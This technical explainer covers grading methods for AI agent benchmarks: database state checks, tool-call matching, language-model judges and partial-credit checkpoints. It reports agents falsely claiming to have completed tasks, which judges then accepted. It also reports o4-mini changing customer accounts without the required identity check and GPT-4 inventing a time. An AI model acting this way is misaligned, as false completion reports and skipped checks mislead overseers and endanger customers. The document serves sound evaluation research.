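AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, tests agents that write code to operate simulated everyday apps, including e-mail, shopping and payments. It grades them by running unit tests on the state of the apps' databases. The tests accept different ways of completing a task, but they also check for unexpected changes, which Trivedi and colleagues call collateral damage. For example, an agent asked to repay a friend for dinner should fail if it sends the right amount but deletes an unrelated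 payment request.

Comparing the state before and after a trial misses a change that the agent made and then reversed. If the agent cancels a hotel booking and makes an identical one a minute later, the records may match at the end, although in a real hotel someone else could have booked the room in between. A log of every write operation would show the cancellation. The comparison also misses effects outside the saved state, such as a message to a customer if the environment doesn't store sent messages.

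### The five criteria in τ²-bench

τ²-bench offers most of these methods as options. Barres and colleagues define five criteria and let each task use the ones it needs.

| Criterion | What the grader checks | Where it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Database check | The final database matches the reference | Bookings, returns and other changes to records |
| Status assertion | A stated condition holds in the final state | Repairs with several possible routes |
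| Natural-language assertion | A statement about the conversation is true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" | Conduct that leaves no exact text or record to match |
| Communicated information | The agent's messages contain the required facts | Questions about prices, savings or dates |
| Action matching | Every call in the stored solution appears in the trajectory | Required steps that don't change the final state |

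The database check and the check on communicated information come from τ-bench. An ordinary program can run four of the five checks, but natural-language assertions require a language-model judge.

A task record in EvalScope's *tau2 bench* documentation shows why one criterion may not be enough. A customer named Raj Sanchez wants to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia, but only for a refund. If the agent says the reservation can't be cancelled, he claims that a company representative has already approved it. The stored solution contains two calls, which look up the customer and the reservation. Neither changes the database, so an agent that did nothing would pass the database check. The list of facts to communicate is also empty, so the record includes a natural-language assertion about what the agent should do.

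Criteria can vary between versions of the same test. Barres and colleagues score telecom tasks with status assertions alone. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a telecom trial as successful if the agent makes all the tool calls correctly and the final state matches the desired one. Under that description, an agent that repaired the phone with different tool calls could fail, though it would pass under the original rule. GPT-5's telecom scores were still similar, at 93.9% in the Inspect version and 95.8% on the public leaderboard. Even so, comparing results from two versions requires knowing which criteria each one applied.

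### Grading the outcome or the tool calls

Some tests compare the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) measures both *exact match*, where the agent's calls must be the same as the reference, and *inclusion*, where the required tools must appear among them. It reports these alongside the accuracy of the final answer. Matching calls can take little compute, because a program can compare names and arguments without running the calls. It also helps a developer find the step at which a trial went wrong.

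An inclusion check, which tests whether the agent made the reference calls, can pass agents that fail the task and reject agents that complete it. Kim and colleagues give the example of a car-fueling task whose reference solution is a single call, `fillTank(amount=20)`. An agent that adds 20 and then 10 more passes because it made the reference call, even though the tank now has too much fuel. An agent that adds 10 twice reaches the right amount but fails because neither call matches the reference.

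The two kinds of grading can also rank models differently. Kim and colleagues score an agent's calls by averaging the share of reference calls it made and how efficiently it worked. GPT-5.1 had the highest call score of the models they tested, at 0.59, but solved only 37% of the tasks on a single attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a call score of 0.43 and solved 47%.

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of calls because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't foresee. *DynSTEER* (2026) raises the same objection to evaluators that rely on a single reference path. In the Davis task, an agent might look up the order before the customer's profile, or check a price twice, which would break an exact match without affecting the customer.

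The argument for checking the calls is that some required steps don't change the final state. In the Davis task, the agent must confirm the customer's identity before processing any return. If it skips that step but processes the right return, the database ends up the same as if it had confirmed the customer's identity, even though a stranger who knew Davis's order number might have been able to make the same return.

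Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, looked for such lapses in τ²-bench trajectories using AgentPex, a tool in which a language model extracts rules from the agent's instructions and checks whether the agent followed them. Of 58 trials in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full reward, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation, though many of the violations were minor. Across all of that model's trials, the most common one was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In a much more serious lapse, another model, o4-mini, went ahead with account changes seven times without the required identity check.

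AgentPex can be too rigid as well. In one trial, a customer asked the agent to cancel duplicate flight reservations, and it cancelled the right two. AgentPex marked the agent down partly because it didn't look up the reservations again afterwards, a step in a plan that AgentPex's own language model had predicted. Checking again may be sensible, but a predicted plan is a weaker basis for failing an agent than a rule in the company's policy.

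The success rule could settle most of the disagreement by requiring only the few steps that policy makes compulsory and leaving the rest of the route to the agent. Anthropic's sample grader for a refund roughly follows this approach. It checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and requires calls to `verify_identity`, `process_refund` and `send_confirmation`, with the refund capped at $100.

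A list of required tools still has a gap, because the agent might verify one customer and refund another, or check the identity only after paying. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) therefore distinguishes between an agent that merely looked something up earlier and one that established the relevant facts about the right person or record before acting. For identity checks, a program can apply this rule:

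for every change to customer c's account at step t, a successful identity check of c must appear at some step u < t.

The rule says nothing about the order of the other calls, so it doesn't penalise an agent for an unusual but legitimate approach.

Tests differ in how much an agent's steps count toward its score. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which studies agents under noisy conditions, counts a task as solved only if the outcome is correct and every step is valid. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) scores only the final state, for simplicity and to keep its results comparable with standard τ-bench scores. It acknowledges that this overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. Requiring every step to be valid makes sense if any deviation is dangerous, but at a shop's returns desk it would fail many agents over details that no customer would notice.

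A developer who controls the environment can sometimes avoid the problem by making a required action leave a record. For example, the identity tool could write an entry to the database for a state check to read. Anthropic's example grader for a security repair similarly checks the security log for a blocked login.

The customer's confirmation is harder to check this way. The agent asks for it in ordinary language, and no tool call records the reply. A program can search for the word "yes" before the return, but it can't reliably determine what the customer agreed to.

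## Having a language model judge whether the goal was reached

A *language-model judge* receives a record of the trial and a description of success, and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. It can usually answer questions of meaning, such as whether a customer's reply of "fine, but only the bottle" covers the return the agent then made. Testers also use one when a correct answer could be worded in many ways, when the result shows only in screenshots, or when they can't read the database.

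### Agent Goal Accuracy with a reference

The OECD's catalogue uses the name Agent Goal Accuracy for a success rate. Ragas, an open-source library for testing applications built on language models, uses it for a judge that scores a single trial. The library's documentation page *Agentic or Tool use* describes one version of the judge with a reference and one without.

In the version with a reference, the judge receives the conversation, including the agent's tool calls and the tools' replies, and a reference outcome written in ordinary language. It works out from the conversation what state the agent reached, compares that with the reference, and returns 1 if the agent achieved the goal and 0 if it didn't.

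In Ragas's example, a customer wants a table at the "nearest best Chinese restaurant" at 8 p.m. The agent searches and offers Golden Dragon and Jade Palace. The customer picks Golden Dragon, the agent books it, and the booking tool returns a confirmation. This outcome matches the reference, "Table booked at one of the chinese restaurants at 8 pm", so the score is 1.

This reference is a condition, like the checking functions in AGIBenchmark, but it is written in words. A table at Jade Palace would also meet it, even though the customer chose the other restaurant.

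The judge infers the end state from the conversation and doesn't query the restaurant's booking system, so the tool's reply is its best evidence. A judge that doesn't see tool replies has only the agent's claim to go on. Traceloop's *Execute agent-goal-accuracy evaluator* documents a judge with the same name that receives only the question, the agent's reply and the reference. In the sample request, the agent writes that it has booked a flight from New York to Los Angeles, and the reference describes that flight as booked. The judge can check that the two match, but not whether a booking exists.

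The score is 0 or 1 because the language model answers one yes-or-no question. A score such as 0.7 would require a rule for how much to deduct for each missing part, and a one-sentence reference doesn't include such a rule.

### Judging without a reference

Without a reference, the judge has to infer both the goal and the outcome. An earlier version of Ragas' *Agentic or Tool use* specifies that the desired outcome comes from the human side of the conversation. Inferring the goal lets a team score conversations that have no written reference, such as those with real customers.

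The judge can get this extra inference wrong. In the restaurant example, it must decide whether "nearest" and "best" are still part of the goal once the customer has picked from a list of two. If the agent misunderstood the request and the customer didn't notice, the judge may treat the agent's misreading as the goal.

Metrics with similar names can also measure different things. DeepEval's *Goal Accuracy* doesn't use a reference either, but it assesses the agent's planning as well as its execution, so its scores aren't comparable with those from Ragas.

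### Judging against assertions

A tester can also replace the single reference with natural-language assertions, as τ²-bench does for some tasks. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, includes a *Goal success rate evaluator* that works with or without assertions. Its judge receives the list of available tools and the full record of messages and tool executions. In basic mode, it infers the user's goals and answers yes or no to whether they were met. If the tester supplies assertions, it judges the session against those instead.

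Strands Agents' basic mode scores partial success as 0 by design. In one example, a user asks for a flight from New York to Los Angeles, and the agent lists the options and asks whether to book one. This scores 0 because the agent hasn't booked anything.

Assertions give the tester more control, but they can be looser than the goal. Strands Agents' sample assertions for a flight to Paris require the agent to confirm the destination, confirm the date and provide "a booking confirmation or next steps". An agent could satisfy all three by confirming the details and explaining how to book, without booking a flight. A tester who wants a booking should require a confirmation from the booking tool for the right city and date.

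### One booking scored both ways

The table below gives invented variations on the restaurant conversation, with the verdicts that a careful judge should return from the conversation alone.

| What happens | With the reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| The tool confirms Golden Dragon at 8 p.m. | 1 | 1 |
| The agent writes that the table is booked but never calls the booking tool | 0 | 0 |
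| The customer picks Golden Dragon, but the agent books Jade Palace at 8 p.m. | 1 | 0 |
| Golden Dragon is full at 8 p.m., the customer accepts 9 p.m. and the tool confirms it | 0 | 1 |
| The tool reports a booking at 8 p.m., but the booking system stores nothing | 1 | 1 |

If the agent claims a booking that no tool result supports, both versions should return 0. The judge can easily overlook the missing result because the agent's last message and the customer's thanks both suggest success. An assertion that the booking tool returned a confirmation would give the judge a specific result to check. A judge given only the request and the agent's reply would probably return 1.

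The Jade Palace booking passes with the reference because the reference is too loose. The task's author has to decide whether the 9 p.m. booking counts as success, given that the customer accepted the change. When the booking system stores nothing, both versions give a false pass, and only checking the system itself would reveal the error.

### How well judges matched experts in 2025

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measures how often judges agree with people. It contains 1,302 trajectories from web agents that ran on four models and attempted 351 tasks from five existing tests. Six experts labelled whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it kept repeating the same actions. On a subset that a second person also labelled, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

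Lù and colleagues then ran 12 judges on the trajectories. They mainly compared *precision*, the share of the trials a judge passed that had really succeeded. No judge reached 70%, so more than 30% of the trials each judge passed were failures. The tests' own rule-based graders had a precision of 83.8%, but their *recall*, the share of real successes that they passed, was only 55.9%. In one WebArena task, the rule accepted only the name of a park, so it rejected a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park.

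These errors changed the measured success rates on WebArena considerably.

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge's scores were too high for every agent, and the rules' scores were too low. Both methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead.

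Judges did much worse on side effects. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, the experts had marked only about 7% of the side effects it reported.

All these models are now well out of date. The expert labels may also be too generous. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 30 trajectories that the experts had called successful and rejected eight under their own guidelines. If so, the judges' true precision was even lower, and the rule-based graders missed fewer real successes than it seemed.

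### Typical errors

Lù and colleagues also read the mistakes of a GPT-4o judge and found that it tended to accept the agent's claims about what it had done. In one trial, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and marked the trial as a success. In another, the agent was supposed to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second item in the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the description.

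The judge also made errors because it misread the task. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only added the cereal to the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it and passed the attempt. In a task about travel time, the agent found the answer on the screen but reported that the task was impossible, and the judge passed that attempt too.

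Judges can also fail at simple arithmetic. A WebArena agent was asked how long a route would take, and the correct answer was 63 minutes. It answered "45 + 8 minutes", which is 53, and WebArena's judge marked it correct. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* estimates that this judge and WebArena's strict string matching together misstate agents' performance by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. A few lines of code would have caught the wrong sum, so where a program can check part of a result, the judge should decide only the rest.

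### Letting the judge check the state

Some errors come from missing evidence, and a better model won't fix those. In *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge each trial from the task and the last five screenshots. Its verdicts matched OSWorld's program checks in 91 of 114 office-software trials, or 80%. Most disagreements arose in tasks with several conditions, where the final screenshots didn't show every change.

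A judge with tools can look for the missing evidence itself. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built one that starts after the agent stops. It inspects the application, lists the task's requirements, and then checks each requirement by reading files, databases and settings. The agent's claim that it has finished can prompt a further check, but it isn't enough on its own to satisfy a requirement.

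Sun and colleagues compared it with a judge that used the same model but read the record in a single call. The figures are the shares of failed trials that each judge marked as successful.

| Test | Single-call judge | Judge with tools |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 27.9% | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% |

The judge with tools also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. The correct answers came from the tests' own programs, which also contain errors. But *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that judges with access to the environment did consistently better than judges that only read, across 516 labelled trajectories from search, data systems and graphical interfaces.

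### Better questions and an "unknown" option

Anthropic's guide recommends letting a judge answer "unknown" when it lacks the evidence to decide. VeriCUA does this by marking each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and abstaining if the unknowns leave the result open. It decided between 70% and 82% of trials, depending on the test, and was right in 89% to 95% of those. Someone still has to settle the remaining trials. Counting them all as failures is simple but marks some successful trials as failed. Under this rule, the judge with tools passed 71% of the successful trials on OSWorld, compared with 75% for the single-call judge.

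Breaking the goal into a checklist of yes-or-no items makes it harder for a judge to overlook a detail, such as whether the cereal was bought. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, has a judge check each trial against a list of criteria. The judge agreed with human annotators about success in 97 of 100 sampled trajectories.

Checklist items need careful drafting, especially if a model writes them. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their judge's improvement to better checklists. Their early checklists included requirements the task had never stated, and some items overlapped, so the judge counted one mistake several times. When the same model call wrote and scored the checklist, the model fitted the items to what the agent had done. In their final version, the model writes the checklist from the task alone, before the judge sees the trajectory.

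Anthropic also advises using a separate judge for each question, so that a polite tone, for example, doesn't affect the verdict on whether the refund went through. There is less direct evidence for this, but separate verdicts at least show which questions a judge handles badly, which a single overall score would hide. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a judge matched human labels 89% of the time on the quality of an answer, 83% on its faithfulness and 81% on its usefulness.

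Switching the judge to a newer model can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Rosset and colleagues took the judge from WebVoyager, another test of web agents, and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2. On their 140 labelled trajectories, the judge passed 10% of the failures, down from 45%, but rejected 44% of the successes, up from 24%.

Their own judge passed 1% of the failures in this set and rejected 32% of the successes, but they had used the set to develop the judge. On 106 trajectories labelled by outside annotators, it passed 8% of failures and rejected 31% of successes. A judge this strict is useful for picking out reliable examples, but it will understate how often an agent succeeds.

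### Calibrating on nearly-right cases

Before relying on a judge, a tester should try it on trials with known results, including successes, obvious failures and failures that look like successes. *OSReward* (2026) collects 1,019 human-labelled trajectories, with a subset of 284 hard ones, many of which the annotators disagreed about. Some are failures whose records read like completed tasks. Sun and colleagues found that a single-call judge was right about 82% of the full collection but only 57% of the hard subset. The accuracy of their own judge fell from 87% to 70%.

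For the restaurant task, nearly-right cases would include a table at the wrong restaurant, a table on the wrong day and a booking that the agent reports but never made. Scripted wrong solutions, like the negative controls in AGIBenchmark, are an easy way to get such cases. The tester should use some of the labelled trials to adjust the judge's prompt and the rest to test the judge.

### Measuring a judge

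Suppose people have labelled 100 trials, and the judge's verdicts compare with theirs as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Task not done | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The nine trials in the second row that the judge passed are false passes, and the four in the first row that it failed are false failures. The usual measures are:

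- accuracy = (36 + 51) / 100 = 87%
- precision = 36 / 45 = 80%
- recall = 36 / 40 = 90%
- false-pass rate = 9 / 60 = 15%
- balanced accuracy = (36/40 + 51/60) / 2 = 87.5%

Many studies also report kappa, the chance-corrected agreement that PARADISE used. Here the judge passes 45% of trials and people pass 40%, so chance agreement is 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.51, and

κ = (0.87 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.73.

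Precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. Suppose the same judge grades a weaker agent that succeeds in 20 trials out of 200. With the same error rates, it passes 18 of the 20 successes and 27 of the 180 failures, so its precision drops to 18 / 45, or 40%. Accuracy can mislead too, since a judge that marked all 200 trials as failures would be right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a test of judges, reports balanced accuracy alongside precision and recall so that successful and failed trials count equally.

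A judge's lenient and strict errors need to be counted separately because they can cancel out in a success rate. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge and human annotators disagreed on 148 individual criteria. The judge was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69.

These figures can be compared with how well humans agree. In *SeekJudge* (2026), which deliberately kept hard cases, a human expert reached a precision of 80.3% and a recall of 84.1%. On the outside annotators' trajectories, Rosset and colleagues' judge agreed with the human labels about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.53 to 0.57.

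Measured agreement also depends on how people produce the labels. Rosset and colleagues had annotators label each trajectory blind, then showed them the judge's reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success, nearly always because the judge had pointed out a failure they had missed. Showing the reasoning can improve the labels, but it makes agreement look higher, so the tester should measure agreement on the blind labels. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, but it counts ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, which favours the judge.

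Annotators also need enough information. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts saw exactly what the judge was given, which was its instructions, the criteria for completion and the changes to the database. This is a fair test of the judge's reasoning, but it can't reveal mistakes caused by evidence that both the judge and the experts lacked. To find those, at least some of the labels should come from people who can check the booking system directly.

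Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Nine false passes among 60 failed trials give a rate of 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 26%. If false passes are the main worry, adding more failed trials would help narrow that range. A new model or prompt can change both error rates, as the switch to GPT-5.2 did, so the tester should run the labelled trials again after every such change.

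## Scoring a multi-step task part by part

The graders described so far give each trial a single verdict. That is enough for a short task like returning a water bottle, but some tasks take an agent hours, and two agents can fail the same task after getting very different amounts of it done. Under binary success, an agent that gets stuck at the login screen scores 0, and so does one that files the whole expense claim except for one receipt.

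Agents often complete only part of a task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a data pipeline. Of the 782 trials, 50 earned at least 95% of the available credit, 241 earned less than 5%, and the other 491 fell in between. Ten of the models fully completed no tasks, so a strict success rate couldn't rank them against one another. One of the ten, Kimi K2.6, earned between 75% and 95% of the credit in five trials.

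To give partial credit on a multi-step task, an author splits it into *checkpoints*, conditions that each test one sub-task. The score depends heavily on how the author words the checkpoints, whether their order matters and how much each one counts.

### Defining a checkpoint

A checkpoint should test a result, however many steps the agent took to reach it. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recommend defining each stage of a task by an acceptance condition. They point out that one shell command can change hundreds of files, while an agent may need many turns to locate a single bug. A condition such as "the integration tests pass" is therefore a much better measure of progress than "the agent has worked for 20 turns".

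*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) sets checkpoints for 175 office tasks in a simulated software company. In one engineering task, the agent has to set up a database server. The checkpoints test whether the agent has copied the code repository, whether the built program exists and whether the server answers requests. A program can check all three, whichever commands the agent used. Other checkpoints test whether extracted data is correct or whether the agent asked the right colleague for missing information. A language model judges the checkpoints that a program can't.

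*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) extended this test to finance with similarly concrete conditions: a file exists at the specified path, its numbers match a recalculation, and a message went out in the required format. Each of the 12 tasks had two versions, one with more of the paths and formats spelled out. Agents generally passed more checkpoints on the more detailed version, so some failures on the briefer one may reflect missing details in the instruction.

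A checkpoint can also return a value between 0 and 1. If a task asks the agent to reproduce a published figure, Li and colleagues give full credit when the result is within a tolerance and steadily less as the error grows. For a game, they may use the share of levels the agent won as the score.

Authors who build tasks from small parts, like the phone faults in τ²-bench, get checkpoints almost for free, because each part already has its own test. But passing every part separately may not be enough. The household-robot test by Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ALFRED*, an ancestor of today's checkpoint scoring, has a task in which the agent must put a hot potato slice on the counter. It has four *goal conditions*:

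- a potato is sliced;
- a slice is heated;
- a slice is on the counter;
- the heated slice and the slice on the counter are the same one.

An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four goal conditions and scores 50%. The last condition requires the slice on the counter to be the one that was heated. Without it, an agent could heat one slice, put another on the counter and get full marks. ALFRED's tasks have 2.55 goal conditions on average.

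The author also has to decide when to test the conditions. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 desktop tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, tests them all on the final state. The agent can then take any route, but checking only the final state misses work that the agent did and later undid. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs its checks every 30 minutes during a three-hour trial, which shows when an agent overwrites work that was already correct.

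### Deciding whether order matters

*OSWORLD 2.0* uses a flat checklist, in which every checkpoint earns its credit independently. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, use a much stricter rule for MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with ordered criteria. If a task has *n* criteria and the final state satisfies the first *ℓ* of them without a gap, then

progress = ℓ / n.

The agent gets no credit for anything it achieved after the first unmet criterion. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of web agents, takes a middle approach. It links particular items through author-defined prerequisites, so a failed item also fails the items that depend on it, but unrelated items keep their credit.

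Suppose a task has six equally weighted items. At the end of a trial, the state satisfies all of them except the second, and only the third depends on the second.

| Rule | Credit |
|---|---|
| Flat checklist | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Prerequisites | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Unbroken run from the start | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The unbroken-run rule makes sense when later work is worthless without the earlier work. It also fits MettleBench, where the agent learns only the first unmet criterion each time it submits its work. The rule would be a poor choice when the agent books a train and a hotel separately, because a mistake with the train would cancel the credit for a correct hotel booking. Prerequisites handle both cases, but the author has to identify the real dependencies.

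*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses nested milestones to score an agent on 35 simulated science experiments, which it carries out with a robot arm. In 30 of them, the agent must determine something, usually a quantity such as the focal length of a lens. These 30 experiments have the following milestones.

| Level | What the agent has achieved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The robot has acted on the apparatus | 10 |
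| L2 | The apparatus is ready for a measurement | 10 |
| L3 | The agent has taken one valid reading | 10 |
| L4 | The valid readings are sufficient for the result | 10 |
| L5 | The result is within tolerance and the supporting evidence is valid | 30 |
| L6 | The bench is back in order, which completes the task | 30 |

A trial's level is the highest one it passes without failing any earlier level. An agent that takes enough readings but misreads a digit reaches L4 and scores 40. If it gets the right answer but doesn't put the apparatus away, it scores 70. The first four levels are minimal conditions that any valid method would meet, so the fixed order doesn't force the agent to follow a particular procedure.

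Some tasks have steps that the agent can do in either order. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, describe a user who wants to send a text message from a phone with no mobile service. Their four milestones are:

1. mobile service is on;
2. the agent has searched the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1;
3. the agent has called the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2;
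4. the message database contains the right number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The grader scores how similar each milestone is to every turn of the conversation, from 0 to 1. It then pairs milestones with turns to get the highest average similarity that the required order allows. An agent can therefore try to send the message, discover that the phone has no service, turn service on and try again without losing credit. Lu and colleagues count the turns separately. However, milestones 2 and 3 require particular tool calls, so this design shares the weakness of other call-matching graders.

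### Letting one failure cancel the credit

Partial credit can give a high score to a trial with a result no one would want. An agent that looks up the right customer, checks the policy correctly and then sends the refund to a stranger might pass three checkpoints out of four.

Lu and colleagues deal with this using *minefields*, events that must not occur. The trial's score is

score = M × 1 if no forbidden event matches, and M × 0 otherwise,

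where M is the average similarity for the milestones. They use minefields mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete. In one example, the agent has to calculate a time difference but has no tool for finding the current time. GPT-4 made up a time and called the calculation tool anyway, so the whole trial scored 0.

Required conditions can work the same way. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, failing a mandatory condition reduces the score to 0 whatever else the agent did. *CAP* (2026), which tests agents that work across several websites, applies this idea to each branch of a tree of items. The other items in a branch count only if the agent passes the critical ones.

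A gate is appropriate when a failure makes the rest of the work useless or harmful. With too many gates, the score effectively becomes pass or fail again. As with the two factors in τ-bench, a developer should record which gate the agent failed.

### Setting the weights

Li and colleagues score their first set of tasks with a weighted average. If a task has K sub-tasks, with weights w₁ to w_K and scores r₁ to r_K between 0 and 1, then

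R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ.

The weights are equal by default, but the final goal gets more weight where needed. A trial counts as solved if R is at least 0.95.

Xu and colleagues give each checkpoint points according to its importance and reserve half the credit for finishing:

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full,

where S_full is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise.

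Suppose a task has five checkpoints with weights 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. The two rules give the following scores.

| Checkpoints passed | Weighted average | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|
| The first four | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All but one of the light ones | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.42 |
| All five | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Passing the last lightly weighted checkpoint adds 0.17 to the weighted average but 0.58 to TheAgentCompany's score. The larger increase suits a task whose result is useful only when complete.

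This bonus can easily mislead readers about how much of the work an agent did. In Xu and colleagues' results, the best agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. From the formula, we can calculate that it earned an average of 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3% of the points across all tasks, and about 26% on the tasks it didn't finish.

A threshold of 0.95 can also count a trial as solved when it has failed a checkpoint. This can't happen in the five-checkpoint example, but an agent that misses one of 27 equal checkpoints still scores 0.963. An author who uses this threshold should give every essential condition more than 5% of the weight or make it a gate. In Li and colleagues' first test, the leading model, Grok 4.5, solved 13 of the 46 tasks at a threshold of 0.95 but only nine at a threshold of 1.

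Equal weights give an agent as much credit for easy checkpoints as for hard ones, and the first checkpoints in a task are often the easiest. For example, copying a repository takes one command, but getting the server to work may take an hour. Li and colleagues put most of the weight on harder hidden cases and little on the simple checks that the agent can see and run itself. Gao and colleagues put 60 of their 100 points on the last two levels.

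Authors also set weights without noticing when they group small checks into larger checkpoints. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of web agents that collect and organise information, reports three kinds of partial credit alongside the success rate. Suppose one checkpoint has a single check, which the agent passes, and another has four, of which it passes three. The trial is a failure under binary success, but its partial credit is

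- 0.50 as the share of checkpoints that are completely correct;
- 0.80 as the share of all checks that are correct;
- 0.88 as the average of the two checkpoints' own scores, 1 and 0.75.

The last method makes the single check worth as much as the other four together. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specification work, sets out that in a deeper tree, an item's share of the score is the product of its shares at each level. If a group carries two-fifths of the task's weight and an item carries a quarter of the group's weight, the item is worth 2/5 × 1/4, or 10% of the score. Calculating these products before running any agent is a quick way to check whether a formatting check is worth more than the payment.

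### Partial scores on long tasks

Tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. Model judges decide 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any one task. The test's builders first checked these judges on labelled examples. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, while GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. Both agents did about half the work, but they differed more in how often they completed tasks than in their partial scores.

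An agent may miss a checkpoint because it never got that far, not because it lacks the ability being tested. To separate these cases, the test's builders labelled trajectories by whether the agent handled a particular difficulty, failed because of it, or never faced it. When a late checkpoint has a low pass rate, a developer likewise needs to check whether the agent failed there or never reached it before trying to fix anything.

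Li and colleagues' second set of tasks includes 30 in which an agent has to reproduce the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program from examples. The average score was 0.221 with binary scoring and 0.653 with partial credit across six stages. Part of this gap comes from where they placed the stages, since easy early stages would raise the partial score without any change in the agents. Partial credit does show differences among failed trials, but a score of 0.653 doesn't mean that the agents did 65% of the work.

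Long time limits also matter, since agents reached 42% of their solutions across all 77 tasks after the first hour. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 37 tasks at the 0.95 threshold.

Writing a good checklist for every task takes time, and many existing tests have only a pass-or-fail grader. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) had a language model write checklists for 87 existing tasks, following rules set by people. Every item had to quote the task's instruction, and the model had no access to trajectories or solutions. A second model then marked each item as met, unmet or undecidable from the record of the trial. Undecidable items didn't count, and one extra item recorded the official verdict, so a failed trial could never get a perfect score.

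Three failed trials of one spreadsheet task scored 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90 with this method. In the trial that scored 0.90, the record supported all nine items on the checklist, but the official grader rejected the saved file. Qin and colleagues also compared trials with and without a *skill*, a set of written procedures that the agent can consult. In one pair where both trials failed, the score was 0.48 higher with the skill. Across 879 such pairs, the score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%, so on these tasks skills often changed how far an agent got, but hurt almost as often as they helped.

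The evidence for the checklist scores themselves is moderate. Without the official verdict, they ranked a passing trial above a failing one about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for a judge that gave one overall score. The confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. When people compared two trials of the same task, the checklist scores matched their judgments 73% of the time and the overall scores 61%. The method also needs informative records. On SWE-bench, the judge couldn't decide 42% of the items, and in 58 of 74 pairs, the successful and failed trials got identical scores.

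### When partial credit reverses a ranking

Suppose agent A finishes five out of ten tasks and makes no progress on the other five, while agent B scores 0.8 on each of the ten but finishes none.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 0% |
| Average partial credit | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| TheAgentCompany's score | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Agent A has the higher success rate, but agent B gets more partial credit. With TheAgentCompany's completion bonus, A scores higher than B. If A finished only three tasks, though, it would score 0.30 with the bonus, and B would still score 0.40 without finishing any tasks.

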